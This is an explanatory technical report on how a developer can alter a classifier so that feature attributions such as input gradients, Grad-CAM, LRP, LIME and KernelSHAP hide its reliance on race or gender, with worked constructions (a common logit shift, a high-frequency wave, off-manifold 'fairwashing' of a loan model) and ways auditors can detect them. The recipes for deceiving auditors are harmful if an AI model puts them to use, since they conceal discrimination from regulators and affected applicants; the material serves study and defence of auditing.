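# How models can be trained or built to give misleading feature attributions

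## Feature attributions and the developer who wants to falsify them

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. For a loan application, the features might be income, debts and age. For a photograph, they are pixels or patches of pixels, and the attribution is usually a heatmap with one score per pixel or patch. Engineers use these scores to debug models. Auditors, meaning here anyone outside the development team who checks a model, use them to look for reliance on a protected feature, which is race, gender, age or anything else on which the decision should not depend. But the scores are computed from the model itself, so whoever controls the model has some control over the scores.

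Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe the situation that most of this literature assumes. A company wants to deploy a neural network that predicts people's income, and regulators will check its accuracy and fairness. They can easily measure accuracy on held-out data, but fairness is harder to check, so they use an attribution method to see whether the model relies on race. The developer discovers that it does. Rather than remove the bias, he alters the model until the attributions look harmless, with almost no loss of accuracy. The regulators see only the altered model. They have no unmanipulated attributions for comparison, because system owners typically disclose neither the original model nor the training data.

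The adversary in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) has the same motive, with a biased classifier for parole, bail or credit decisions. The auditor has less access here. She can submit inputs and see outputs, but not the weights (the learned numbers that define the model). Her access determines which attribution methods she can run, and therefore which ones the developer has to fool.

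### Methods that work from gradients and weights

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). For example, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Most of the methods below explain the logit of one class, written f(x) for an input x.

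A toy loan model computes its approval logit as 0.5 × income − 2 × r, where income is in tens of thousands of dollars and r is 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else. The **input gradient**, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output f changes with small changes in feature xᵢ. In the toy model, it is 0.5 for income and −2 for r for every applicant. In a deep network, it varies from input to input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw heatmaps of the image areas that matter for a given class.

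**Gradient times input** multiplies that rate by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. A minority applicant earning $60,000 gets 3 for income and −2 for race, which add up to her logit of 1. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that this is a sensible way to divide up a linear model's score. They also note that if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the classifier depends on it. Similarly, race scores exactly 0 for every majority applicant in the toy loan model, even though no one has manipulated anything yet.

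Both methods look only at the slope at the input itself, and a function can be flat there after a steep climb. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, picks a baseline input x′ (for images, often an all-black one), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

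(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), but they depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives x₂ a score of 1 and x₁ a score of 0.

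**SmoothGrad** addresses a different weakness, the noisiness of gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply along a path between two images that people can't tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added: (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂x. On ImageNet photographs, noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

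**Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP)**, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the output f(x) as a fixed amount of relevance and hands it back through the network layer by layer until it reaches the input. In the basic rule, a neuron k with relevance R_k passes to each of its input neurons i the share

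R_k · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where a is a neuron's activation and w the weight on the connection. If a neuron holds relevance 2 and its two inputs fed it 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. On the toy loan model the rule gives 3 and −2, the same as gradient times input. That is no coincidence: for ReLU networks without bias terms, Sarpong and Commey list a known result that one common variant of LRP reduces to gradient times input. It is one reason to expect transfer, the case in which a change aimed at one attribution method also misleads another.

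**Grad-CAM** (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes heatmaps for convolutional image networks. It uses the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer, small grids that record where in the image the network detected some pattern. Each map gets a weight αₖ, the gradient of the class logit with respect to that map, averaged over all grid positions. The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the one for "boxer" covers the dog. The heatmaps are coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells for the VGG network in the paper.

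### Methods that only send queries

**LIME** needs none of the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the input, ask the model for its output on each, and fit a simple linear model g to the answers, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. Formally, LIME minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ records which parts of the original it keeps, π(z) shrinks with distance and Ω penalises complicated explanations. (For classifiers, f here is a class probability rather than a logit.) The coefficients of g are the attribution. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For images, the altered copies have some patches greyed out.

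**KernelSHAP** estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a model outputs 1 only for applicants who have both a job and a clean credit record, and the starting point is someone with neither. Whichever feature comes first adds nothing, and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each gets one half. For M features the general formula is

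φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so exact calculation soon becomes hopeless. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a linear regression of LIME's kind, with one particular choice of weights, has the Shapley values as its solution. KernelSHAP runs that regression on a sample of the sets.

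For a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). If half of all applicants in the toy loan example belong to the minority, race gets a score of −1 for them and +1 for everyone else. Every applicant has a nonzero score for race, which removes the blind spot of gradient times input.

Computing v(S) requires filling in the features outside S, because a loan model cannot process a form with blanks in it. KernelSHAP copies in values from a set of background records, as if every feature were independent of the others, so a 19-year-old applicant may keep her age and get someone else's thirty years of employment. LIME's copies can be just as odd. The tabular version that Slack and colleagues used adds random noise to every column, so a count of prior convictions can become a fraction.

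Real records and images fill only a small, lower-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold, because their features vary together in regular ways. Both methods try to isolate the effect of one feature by varying it separately from the rest. This breaks those regularities and produces off-manifold queries, which describe no real person or picture. Filling in the missing features with values that fit the known ones would avoid many of these queries, but it requires estimating how every set of features depends on every other, which is rarely practical. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that such inputs could distort attributions.

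Slack and colleagues checked how much these inputs differ from real data. They made LIME-style altered copies of the records in COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. Even after they projected both sets down to two dimensions, the copies fell in a visibly different pattern from the real defendants. If a model can recognise such queries, a dishonest developer can choose its outputs for them freely, because no real decision depends on what it outputs for a nonexistent person.

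The gradient methods are not all confined to real data either, as the last column shows.

| Method | What it needs | Where it evaluates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, gradient times input | Gradients, normally from the weights | At the input |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, normally from the weights | Between the baseline and the input |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients, normally from the weights | At noisy copies of the input |
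| LRP | Weights and activations | At the input |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations of one layer | At the input |
| LIME | Outputs only | At altered copies of the input |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | At mixtures of the input and background records |

An auditor who can only query the model could still approximate an input gradient by changing one feature at a time by a small amount. With a dozen features this takes few queries, provided the model returns scores and not just yes or no.

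### Changing the model

An attribution depends on the input x and the model's weights θ, and *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) sorts attacks by which of the two the adversary alters. An attack on the input makes a change to one image, usually too small to see, that alters its heatmap but not the model's prediction. An attack on the weights shifts the attributions of all inputs at once. A dishonest developer needs the second kind because the auditor picks the test cases and the developer can't alter them. Heo and colleagues found that the changes they made to heatmaps carried over to the whole ImageNet validation set.

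For most methods, the developer cannot falsify attributions by rearranging the weights while keeping the model's function the same. Two networks that give the same output on every possible input also have the same input gradients, and therefore the same Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scores. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs. LRP is an exception, since Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give different scores to networks that compute an identical function. For the other methods, the manipulated model (this report's term for a model deliberately changed to falsify its attributions) has to behave differently from the original somewhere. The obvious place is away from the real data, where nobody measures accuracy, and correct predictions on real data constrain the gradients surprisingly little.

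A successful manipulation must meet two conditions. First, predictions on real data must stay nearly the same. Noppel and colleagues note that some attacks are designed to preserve the original model's outputs, while others are designed only to keep accuracy high, which is a much weaker standard. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 85% accurate can disagree on as many as 30% of cases if they make their mistakes on different people. Fidelity, the share of real inputs on which the manipulated and original models give the same prediction, is therefore the better measure. Second, the attributions must mislead. The developer may want a specific false attribution, such as a heatmap that always highlights the corner of the image, or may just want race to drop out of the top few features.

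The second condition is hard to establish because a changed attribution is not necessarily a false one. Suppose the developer retrains his model until race scores close to zero. The model may still use race while the attribution hides it, or the retraining may have stopped the model from using race, in which case the low score is correct and he has fixed the problem he was trying to conceal. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, since other columns may carry much of the same information as race. In the income example of Heo and colleagues, LRP gave high importance to race and sex before the manipulation but not after, and accuracy was essentially unchanged, which is consistent with either explanation.

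So in every case we need to know whether the model still uses the hidden feature. Slack and colleagues built their biased classifier to decide real records by the protected feature alone, so an attribution that ranks that feature low is plainly wrong. When a model has learned its own rule, the natural test is to change only an applicant's race and see whether the decision flips. This test is imperfect, though, because the edited record may itself be an off-manifold query.

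## Why a classifier's predictions do not fix its input gradients

In the simplest case, a developer can change a classifier's heatmaps without changing any of its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that gradient methods usually explain the logit of one class, while accuracy tests use, and users see, only the softmax probabilities. Two networks can produce the same probabilities for every input but have different logit gradients.

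### Adding the same function to every logit

Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to all the logits, so that each fᵢ becomes fᵢ + g. The probability of class c is then

exp(f_c + g) / Σ_k exp(f_k + g) = exp(g) exp(f_c) / [exp(g) Σ_k exp(f_k)] = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

The factor exp(g) cancels, so every probability stays the same at every input, realistic or not. The cross-entropy loss, which training minimises, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it stays the same too. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

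Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, with logits 2x₁ and 0. The prediction depends only on x₁, and the gradient of the first logit is (2, 0). Adding g = −2x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits changes them to 5x₂ and −2x₁ + 5x₂. The gradient of the first is now (0, 5), which attributes the prediction entirely to x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on it. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the logits change from 2 and 0 to 5 and 3, but the probabilities remain 0.88 and 0.12.

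The developer can make one class's logit equal to any function h by choosing g = h − f₁. He can't choose every logit freely, because adding the same g to each one leaves the differences between them unchanged. Suppose the toy loan model has one logit for "approve", 0.5 × income − 2r, and one for "deny", fixed at 0. Adding 2r to both gives 0.5 × income for "approve" and 2r for "deny". An auditor who computes attributions only for "approve" will find a score of zero for race, although the model's predictions are the same as before. She will find race if she also checks "deny". The trick fails if the model converts a single logit directly into a probability, as many two-class models do, because adding g to that logit changes the probability.

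Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this with VGG19, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Their g was ten times the summed activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits moved to the top-left corner in pictures of a football, a maze and a dog, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. The paper shows a handful of images and no measurements, but the proof establishes that the predictions are unchanged. The move to the corner is a little surprising, because Grad-CAM's standard formula averages each feature map's gradient over all positions, so this g should raise the weight of every map equally and pull the heatmap towards wherever total activation is highest. Perhaps their version kept the gradients separate by position.

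More training does not undo the change, because the loss does not depend on g and its derivative with respect to g is therefore zero. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a version that needs no conspicuous extra connection in the network, only the existing weights of the last layer. Increasing every class's weight on one feature map by the same amount raises all logits equally, so the probabilities do not change, but that feature map contributes more to the heatmap.

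### Gradients that escape the shift

Adding g to every logit does not change the difference between two logits, because (f₁ + g) − (f₂ + g) = f₁ − f₂. In the two-feature example, the gradient of this difference is (2, 0) both before and after g is added. With many classes, an auditor can subtract the average of all the logits from the one she wants to explain, which also removes g.

The gradient of the loss is immune as well. For class i the loss is ℓᵢ = −fᵢ + log Σ_j exp(f_j), and its gradient is

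∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

Adding g to every logit contributes −∇g + Σ_j p_j ∇g to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of a probability is also unchanged. Adding g does not affect LIME or KernelSHAP either when they are run on class probabilities rather than logits.

One reason to use logits is that the gradients of the alternatives shrink when the model is confident. In the example, the slope of the first class's loss with respect to x₁ is −2(1 − p₁). This is about −0.24 at x₁ = 1 but about −0.00009 at x₁ = 5, although the prediction still depends only on x₁. The slope of the logit difference stays at 2. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, recommend probabilities in general but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing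 gradients. Integrated Gradients is less affected, because part of its path from the baseline usually lies where the model is less certain.

Attributions can still be ambiguous after the right output is chosen. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compared two digit classifiers that differed only in whether pixels were encoded from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, with the first layer's biases adjusted to compensate. The classifiers had the same predictions and the same raw gradients. Gradient times input gave different heatmaps for the two, as did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, because both methods multiply gradients by the input's distance from zero, and zero stands for a different brightness in each encoding.

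### A small, fast wave

Srinivas and Fleuret's second construction also changes the loss gradient, with only a tiny change in the loss. It adds a small, high-frequency wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. The wave never exceeds ε, but its slope is εm cos(mx), which reaches εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 while its slope changes by up to 1,000. With D input features, the total change in the gradient can reach D times that.

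No test set would reveal this wave. One full cycle takes about six millionths of a unit, while neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, scaled from 0 to 1, are about 0.004 apart, so more than 600 cycles fit between them. A developer can build the wave into a classifier by adding it to only one logit. Log-probabilities then change by at most 0.001, and a prediction can flip only if the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other. Unlike the common shift, this also changes the differences between that logit and the others.

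However, the wave barely affects methods that compare outputs at well-separated points. If an auditor changes a feature by 0.01 and divides the change in the loss by 0.01, the wave can alter her estimate by at most 0.2. The wave has similarly little effect on LIME and KernelSHAP. SmoothGrad would average the wave away given enough noisy copies, but with 50, a typical error of about 100 would remain.

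Limiting a model's curvature rules out the wave. If two functions of one variable differ by at most ε everywhere, and the second derivative of their difference never exceeds M in magnitude, then their slopes differ by at most √(2εM). For ε = 0.001 and M = 10, that is about 0.14. The wave's second derivative reaches εm², or one billion, which is far above this M. If a model's curvature were guaranteed to be modest, close agreement in predictions would therefore imply reasonably close agreement in gradients. The common shift could still change the gradients, because g can be as smooth as a straight line.

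Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, reach the same conclusion for image generators. Diffusion models make images by removing noise step by step, and a classifier's gradient can steer them towards a chosen class, so errors in the gradient directly harm the images. Sahu and colleagues again add high-frequency perturbations to construct classifiers whose probabilities come arbitrarily close to the true ones while the gradient error grows without limit. Under smoothness conditions, they prove that if the KL divergence (a measure of the gap between predicted and true probabilities) is ε², the mean squared gradient error is at most of order dε, where d is the number of input dimensions. They also show that this rate is essentially the best possible. Reducing the KL divergence 100-fold therefore lowers the bound on the gradient error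 only tenfold.

### The implicit density hypothesis

If training leaves gradients so free, it is odd that heatmaps from ordinary networks so often land on the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's proposed explanation builds on Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, who read a classifier's logits as a statement about how common each image is. Define the joint density of an image x and a class i as

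p(x, i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal one. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax, so this reading fits any classifier. It also gives the common shift a meaning: adding g changes how likely the model implicitly rates the image as a whole, and leaves the class probabilities for that image alone. Ordinary training uses only the class probabilities, and Grathwohl and colleagues put the unused freedom to work by training the density as well.

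If all classes are equally common, the logit gradient ∇fᵢ equals the gradient of log p(x | i), so it points in the direction that would make x more typical of class i. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that heatmaps look sensible because this implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images in each class. On that view, a heatmap of a dog highlights the dog because the network has learned what dogs look like, and the heatmap may give little information about how the network distinguishes a dog from a wolf.

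To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and changed how well the implicit density fitted the images. The tool for improving the fit was score-matching, which pulls the gradient of the model's log-density towards that of the data. The true density is unknown, but an identity from 2005 rewrites the objective, up to a constant, as the average over real images of

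trace(∇²fᵢ) + ½‖∇fᵢ‖²

Minimising the first term, the total curvature of the logit, makes the logit curve downwards around real images. The second term makes the logit flat at the images themselves. Together they put real images at peaks of the density. Computing the curvature exactly takes a lot of computation, so the training estimates it from how much the logit rises on average when a little random noise is added to the image. Anti-score-matching instead pushes the curvature up to a set threshold. A fourth network had only a penalty on the size of its gradients.

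They scored each implicit density with the GAN-test. They started from random inputs, repeatedly changed each one in the direction that raised one class's logit, and counted how often an independently trained classifier assigned the results to that class.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
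| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The quality of the heatmaps followed the same pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks trained with score-matching and gradient-norm regularisation did best, and the one trained with anti-score-matching did worst. This might only mean that some networks tolerate missing pixels better, so they repeated the test using the baseline network for all the predictions and each of the four networks' gradients to select the pixels. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-regularised networks were better than the baseline's own at identifying pixels that the baseline could do without. This result is hard to reconcile with treating a heatmap as a description of the particular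 network it came from.

So changing the training objective changes the gradients in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But the experiment doesn't show whether this is due to a better density or a smoother function. Score-matching also penalises large gradients, and the network trained with that penalty alone had the best GAN-test score without any explicit density training. The scores are also sensitive to settings. In a sweep over 20 combinations of two score-matching parameters, one reached 85.64% with an accuracy of 75.37%, both better than the version in the table, but seven scored below the baseline.

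The tests also do not establish that ordinary networks have a realistic implicit density, which the hypothesis requires. One result suggests otherwise, because the baseline network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret say they have not explained why ordinary training would align the density with the data. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, or at least advise using them only with score-matched or gradient-regularised models.

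### Later evidence

Later work supports the density reading mostly for adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) mapped the implied density around a real CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary classifier, the density was low at the image and changed sharply nearby. Adversarial training made the density higher and flatter, and following its gradients from random noise then produced recognisable pictures.

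Srinivas later revised the explanation with Bordt and Lakkaraju in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They argue that gradients look meaningful when a model is less sensitive to changes that lead away from the data manifold than to changes along it. They prove that, for very small changes, this is equivalent to the gradient lying close to the manifold. They add that an ideal classifier's gradients would follow only the part of the image that carries information about the class, such as the bird and not the branches behind it, so a model does not need to fit the whole image distribution well to produce a meaningful heatmap.

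Their experiments compared classifiers' gradients with density gradients estimated separately by diffusion models. As CIFAR-10 networks were trained to be more robust, the similarity rose, peaked at moderate robustness and then fell. Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to changes away from the manifold than along it, and their gradients did not resemble the density's. These results fit the density hypothesis for moderately robust networks but count against it for ordinary ones. *GradCheck* (2024) reports something similar for an ordinary classifier applied to the noisy images inside a diffusion model. The classifier's gradients at successive steps were nearly at right angles to each other, as random directions would be.

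Input gradients may pick out useful pixels less reliably than they seem to. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept, the pixels that ordinary ResNets ranked highest were less useful than the ones they ranked lowest. Adversarially trained networks ranked pixels roughly in order of usefulness.

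Shah and colleagues also built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 placed at random in the top or bottom half and a meaningless pattern in the other half. Networks classified these with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, so an auditor can get a misleading heatmap even when the developer has done nothing wrong. The problem disappeared when the digit was always at the top, which suggests that gradients also mark places where the evidence lies in *other* images. The pixel-ranking results held for loss gradients too, so a gradient can be unaffected by the common shift and still be a poor explanation.

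The order that input gradients do show may come partly from stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which updates the weights in steps computed from small batches of data. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that it might act as a hidden penalty on gradient size. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a mechanism. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so a small change in those weights and a small change in the input affect the network through the same product. Training with large steps and small batches tends to reach solutions where the output is insensitive to small changes in the weights, and such solutions tend to be insensitive to small changes in the input too. The paper reports this pattern in a small network on pictures of clothing and a larger one on CIFAR-10.

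Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, extend the argument from slopes to curvature. They prove, under idealised assumptions about training close to convergence, that a higher learning rate leads to lower curvature with respect to the input, and they found steadier gradient attributions in their experiments. This would explain why nothing like the fast wave appears unintentionally. But they worked with log-probabilities, which the common shift does not affect, so their result can't explain why logit gradients are orderly.

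A simpler reason applies to the common shift. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit j is p_j − y_j, where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. If the logits come from one final layer of weights, plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the classes' weight vectors at its small random starting value. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks this average further. (Optimisers such as Adam can change it because they rescale the step for each weight separately.) A common shift changes the average logit, and little in this training pushes that average towards a strong pattern of its own.

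These tendencies don't constrain a developer who edits the weights directly or writes their own training objective. Both constructions above work at every input, and the developer has even more freedom to change the gradients if the predictions need to stay the same only on real data.

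## A loan model and image classifiers changed only away from the data

A classifier's outputs on real data determine its slope along the data manifold, where a short step leads to another realistic input, but not its slope in directions that lead off the manifold. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that a developer can choose the off-manifold slopes freely without changing any prediction on the manifold.

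Changing a model only off the data manifold can make the gradient of any output misleading, including the gradients of probabilities and differences between logits, which adding the same term to every logit leaves unchanged. However, it also changes the model's predictions on unrealistic inputs.

### A loan model with one redundant column

A bank scores applicants on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, scaled so that the highest income in the data is 1. The score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, and the logistic function turns it into a probability of approval. If the bank approves everyone with a probability above one half (a score above 0), gender alone decides, because the richest woman scores −0.8 and the poorest man just over 0.9. The gradient of the score, (0.9, 0.1), makes the discrimination obvious.

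To hide it, the developer adds a third column, the taxes each applicant has paid. All income is taxed at 40%, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant. He adds 1,000 times this quantity to the score:

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)
= 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1000 × taxes

No real applicant's score changes. Gradient times input, however, now gives very different contributions for a woman with an income of 1:

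| Feature | Her value | Original contribution | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Taxes | 0.4 | 0 | −400 |
| Total score | | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Gender's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls from 90% to about 0.1%. LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline give the same numbers because the score is linear. KernelSHAP also gives misleading attributions because it fills in income and taxes as if they were independent. If the average income is 0.2, it attributes about 320 to her income and −320 to her taxes.

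The auditor can detect the manipulation by adding the contributions of income and taxes. Their sum is 0.1 for any multiplier, compared with −0.9 for gender. But she has to know which columns determine each other, and in a real dataset the relation may involve many columns and hold only approximately. She could also change the woman's gender from −1 to 1, which would raise the score from −0.8 to 1. The edited record is still realistic here because Anders and colleagues generated the applicants artificially and drew gender and income independently.

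The multiplier leaves gender's own contribution at −0.9 and only makes it look negligible next to the other two. With another redundant column, the developer could remove that contribution altogether. Suppose the form also asks for a title, coded as 1 for Mr and −1 for Mrs or Ms, so that title − gender is zero for every applicant. Adding 0.9 × (title − gender) to the score gives gender a weight of exactly zero and moves the discrimination to the title. An auditor would probably recognise a title as a stand-in for gender, but she might miss a combination of several columns that is equivalent to gender.

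Large multipliers make the model sensitive to small errors in the data. If a clerk enters the woman's tax bill 0.3% too low, her score rises by 1.2 and she gets the loan. A man with the same income loses his loan if the clerk's entry is 0.3% too high. With a multiplier of 10, the entry would have to be wrong by more than 20% to change either decision, but gender's share of the woman's attribution would be 10%. A larger multiplier therefore hides gender's influence better but causes more wrong decisions on data that are slightly off the manifold, as real data usually are.

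Limiting curvature rules out the fast wave of the previous section but does not prevent this manipulation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) uses such a limit to defend against attacks on the input. If the norm of the matrix of second derivatives never exceeds H, then the gradient changes by at most H × L between two inputs joined by a path of length L. The loan score is linear, so H is zero and the gradient is the same for every applicant, but the attributions are still misleading.

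### The general theorem

The loan example depends on an expression that is zero for all real data but has a nonzero gradient. Such expressions also exist when the data lie on a curved manifold. Suppose the real data lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 and the model's output is x₁, so its gradient is (1, 0). The expression (x₁² + x₂² − 1)/2 is zero everywhere on the circle, and its gradient is (x₁, x₂), which points straight outwards. Subtracting 5/3 of this expression from the model leaves the output on the circle unchanged, but at the point (0.6, 0.8) the model's gradient becomes (0, −4/3), so the attribution moves entirely from x₁ to x₂.

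The developer has less freedom at the point (0, 1). The x₁ direction runs along the circle there, so the slope for x₁ has to stay at 1. All he can do is give x₂ a much larger slope.

The theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Let S be the data manifold, with d dimensions, inside the D-dimensional space of possible inputs. Near any point of S, choose coordinates so that the first d run along S and the other D − d lead off it. Take any smooth function f on S and any off-manifold slopes v_{d+1}, …, v_D that vary smoothly over S. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole space such that, for every x in S,

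F(x) = f(x)

∇F(x) = (∂₁f(x), …, ∂_d f(x), v_{d+1}(x), …, v_D(x))

A function defined only on S, the set where the data lie, can be extended to all inputs with any slopes we like in the directions that leave S, provided S does not cross itself and contains its own limit points. Anders and colleagues suspect the result is obvious to differential geometers, who seldom need it.

The proof starts with a small patch of the manifold. Write a for the d coordinates along S and b for the D − d coordinates off it, with b = 0 on S itself. On this patch, define

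F(a, b) = f(a) + Σⱼ vⱼ(a) bⱼ

At b = 0 the sum vanishes, so F equals f. The slope with respect to bⱼ is vⱼ, as required. The slope with respect to a coordinate aᵢ is ∂f/∂aᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂vⱼ/∂aᵢ, which reduces to ∂f/∂aᵢ at b = 0.

A curved manifold may need many such patches, each with its own function F_p. The proof blends them into F = Σ_p ψ_p F_p, where the ψ_p are smooth weights that add up to 1 on and near S. Every F_p equals f on S, so F does too. Differentiating F on S produces an extra term, f × ∇(Σ_p ψ_p), which is zero because the weights add up to a constant. The slopes of F on S are therefore weighted averages of the slopes of the F_p, which already agree.

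The manipulated model F has the same training, validation and test loss as the original classifier, whose output is f, provided all the data lie exactly on S. The proof covers the input gradient directly. For gradient times input, the developer divides each target score by the input value. This is impossible where the value is zero, so he has to shift the data or accept zero scores there. The same argument covers one variant of LRP in ReLU networks.

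The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists. It doesn't guarantee that a particular network can represent it or that training will find it.

### What the bound d/D promises

The developer can't choose the d slopes along the manifold, so his heatmap will usually differ somewhat from the target. To bound the difference, Anders and colleagues rescale the original gradient and the target so that every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. Each of the d fixed slopes then differs from its target by at most 1, and the other D − d match exactly, so the mean squared error is at most

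(1/D) × [d × 1² + (D − d) × 0²] = d/D

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so D = 3,072. If we assume d = 30, the bound is about 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1 per score on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

How useful this guarantee is depends on the target. If the target is a drawing that gives a score of 0.5 to one tenth of the values and 0 to the rest, a blank heatmap would have a mean squared error of 0.025. A guarantee of 0.01 is better, but not by a large margin. If d were 100, the guarantee would be 0.033, which even a blank heatmap would satisfy.

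The bound also applies to the average over all scores, so a few scores can be far from the target. If the 30 fixed directions were 30 individual pixel values, the scores for those pixels could all be as far from the target as the scale allows. An auditor who knew which pixels to check would then find the original attribution intact there.

But a manipulation can succeed even when the bound guarantees almost nothing. The loan model has D = 3 and d = 2, so d/D is 0.67. The developer still succeeds because the off-manifold slopes are so large that the fixed ones are negligible by comparison. In general, if he makes these slopes large enough and the auditor looks only at relative scores, the only remaining error is the part of the target that lies along the manifold.

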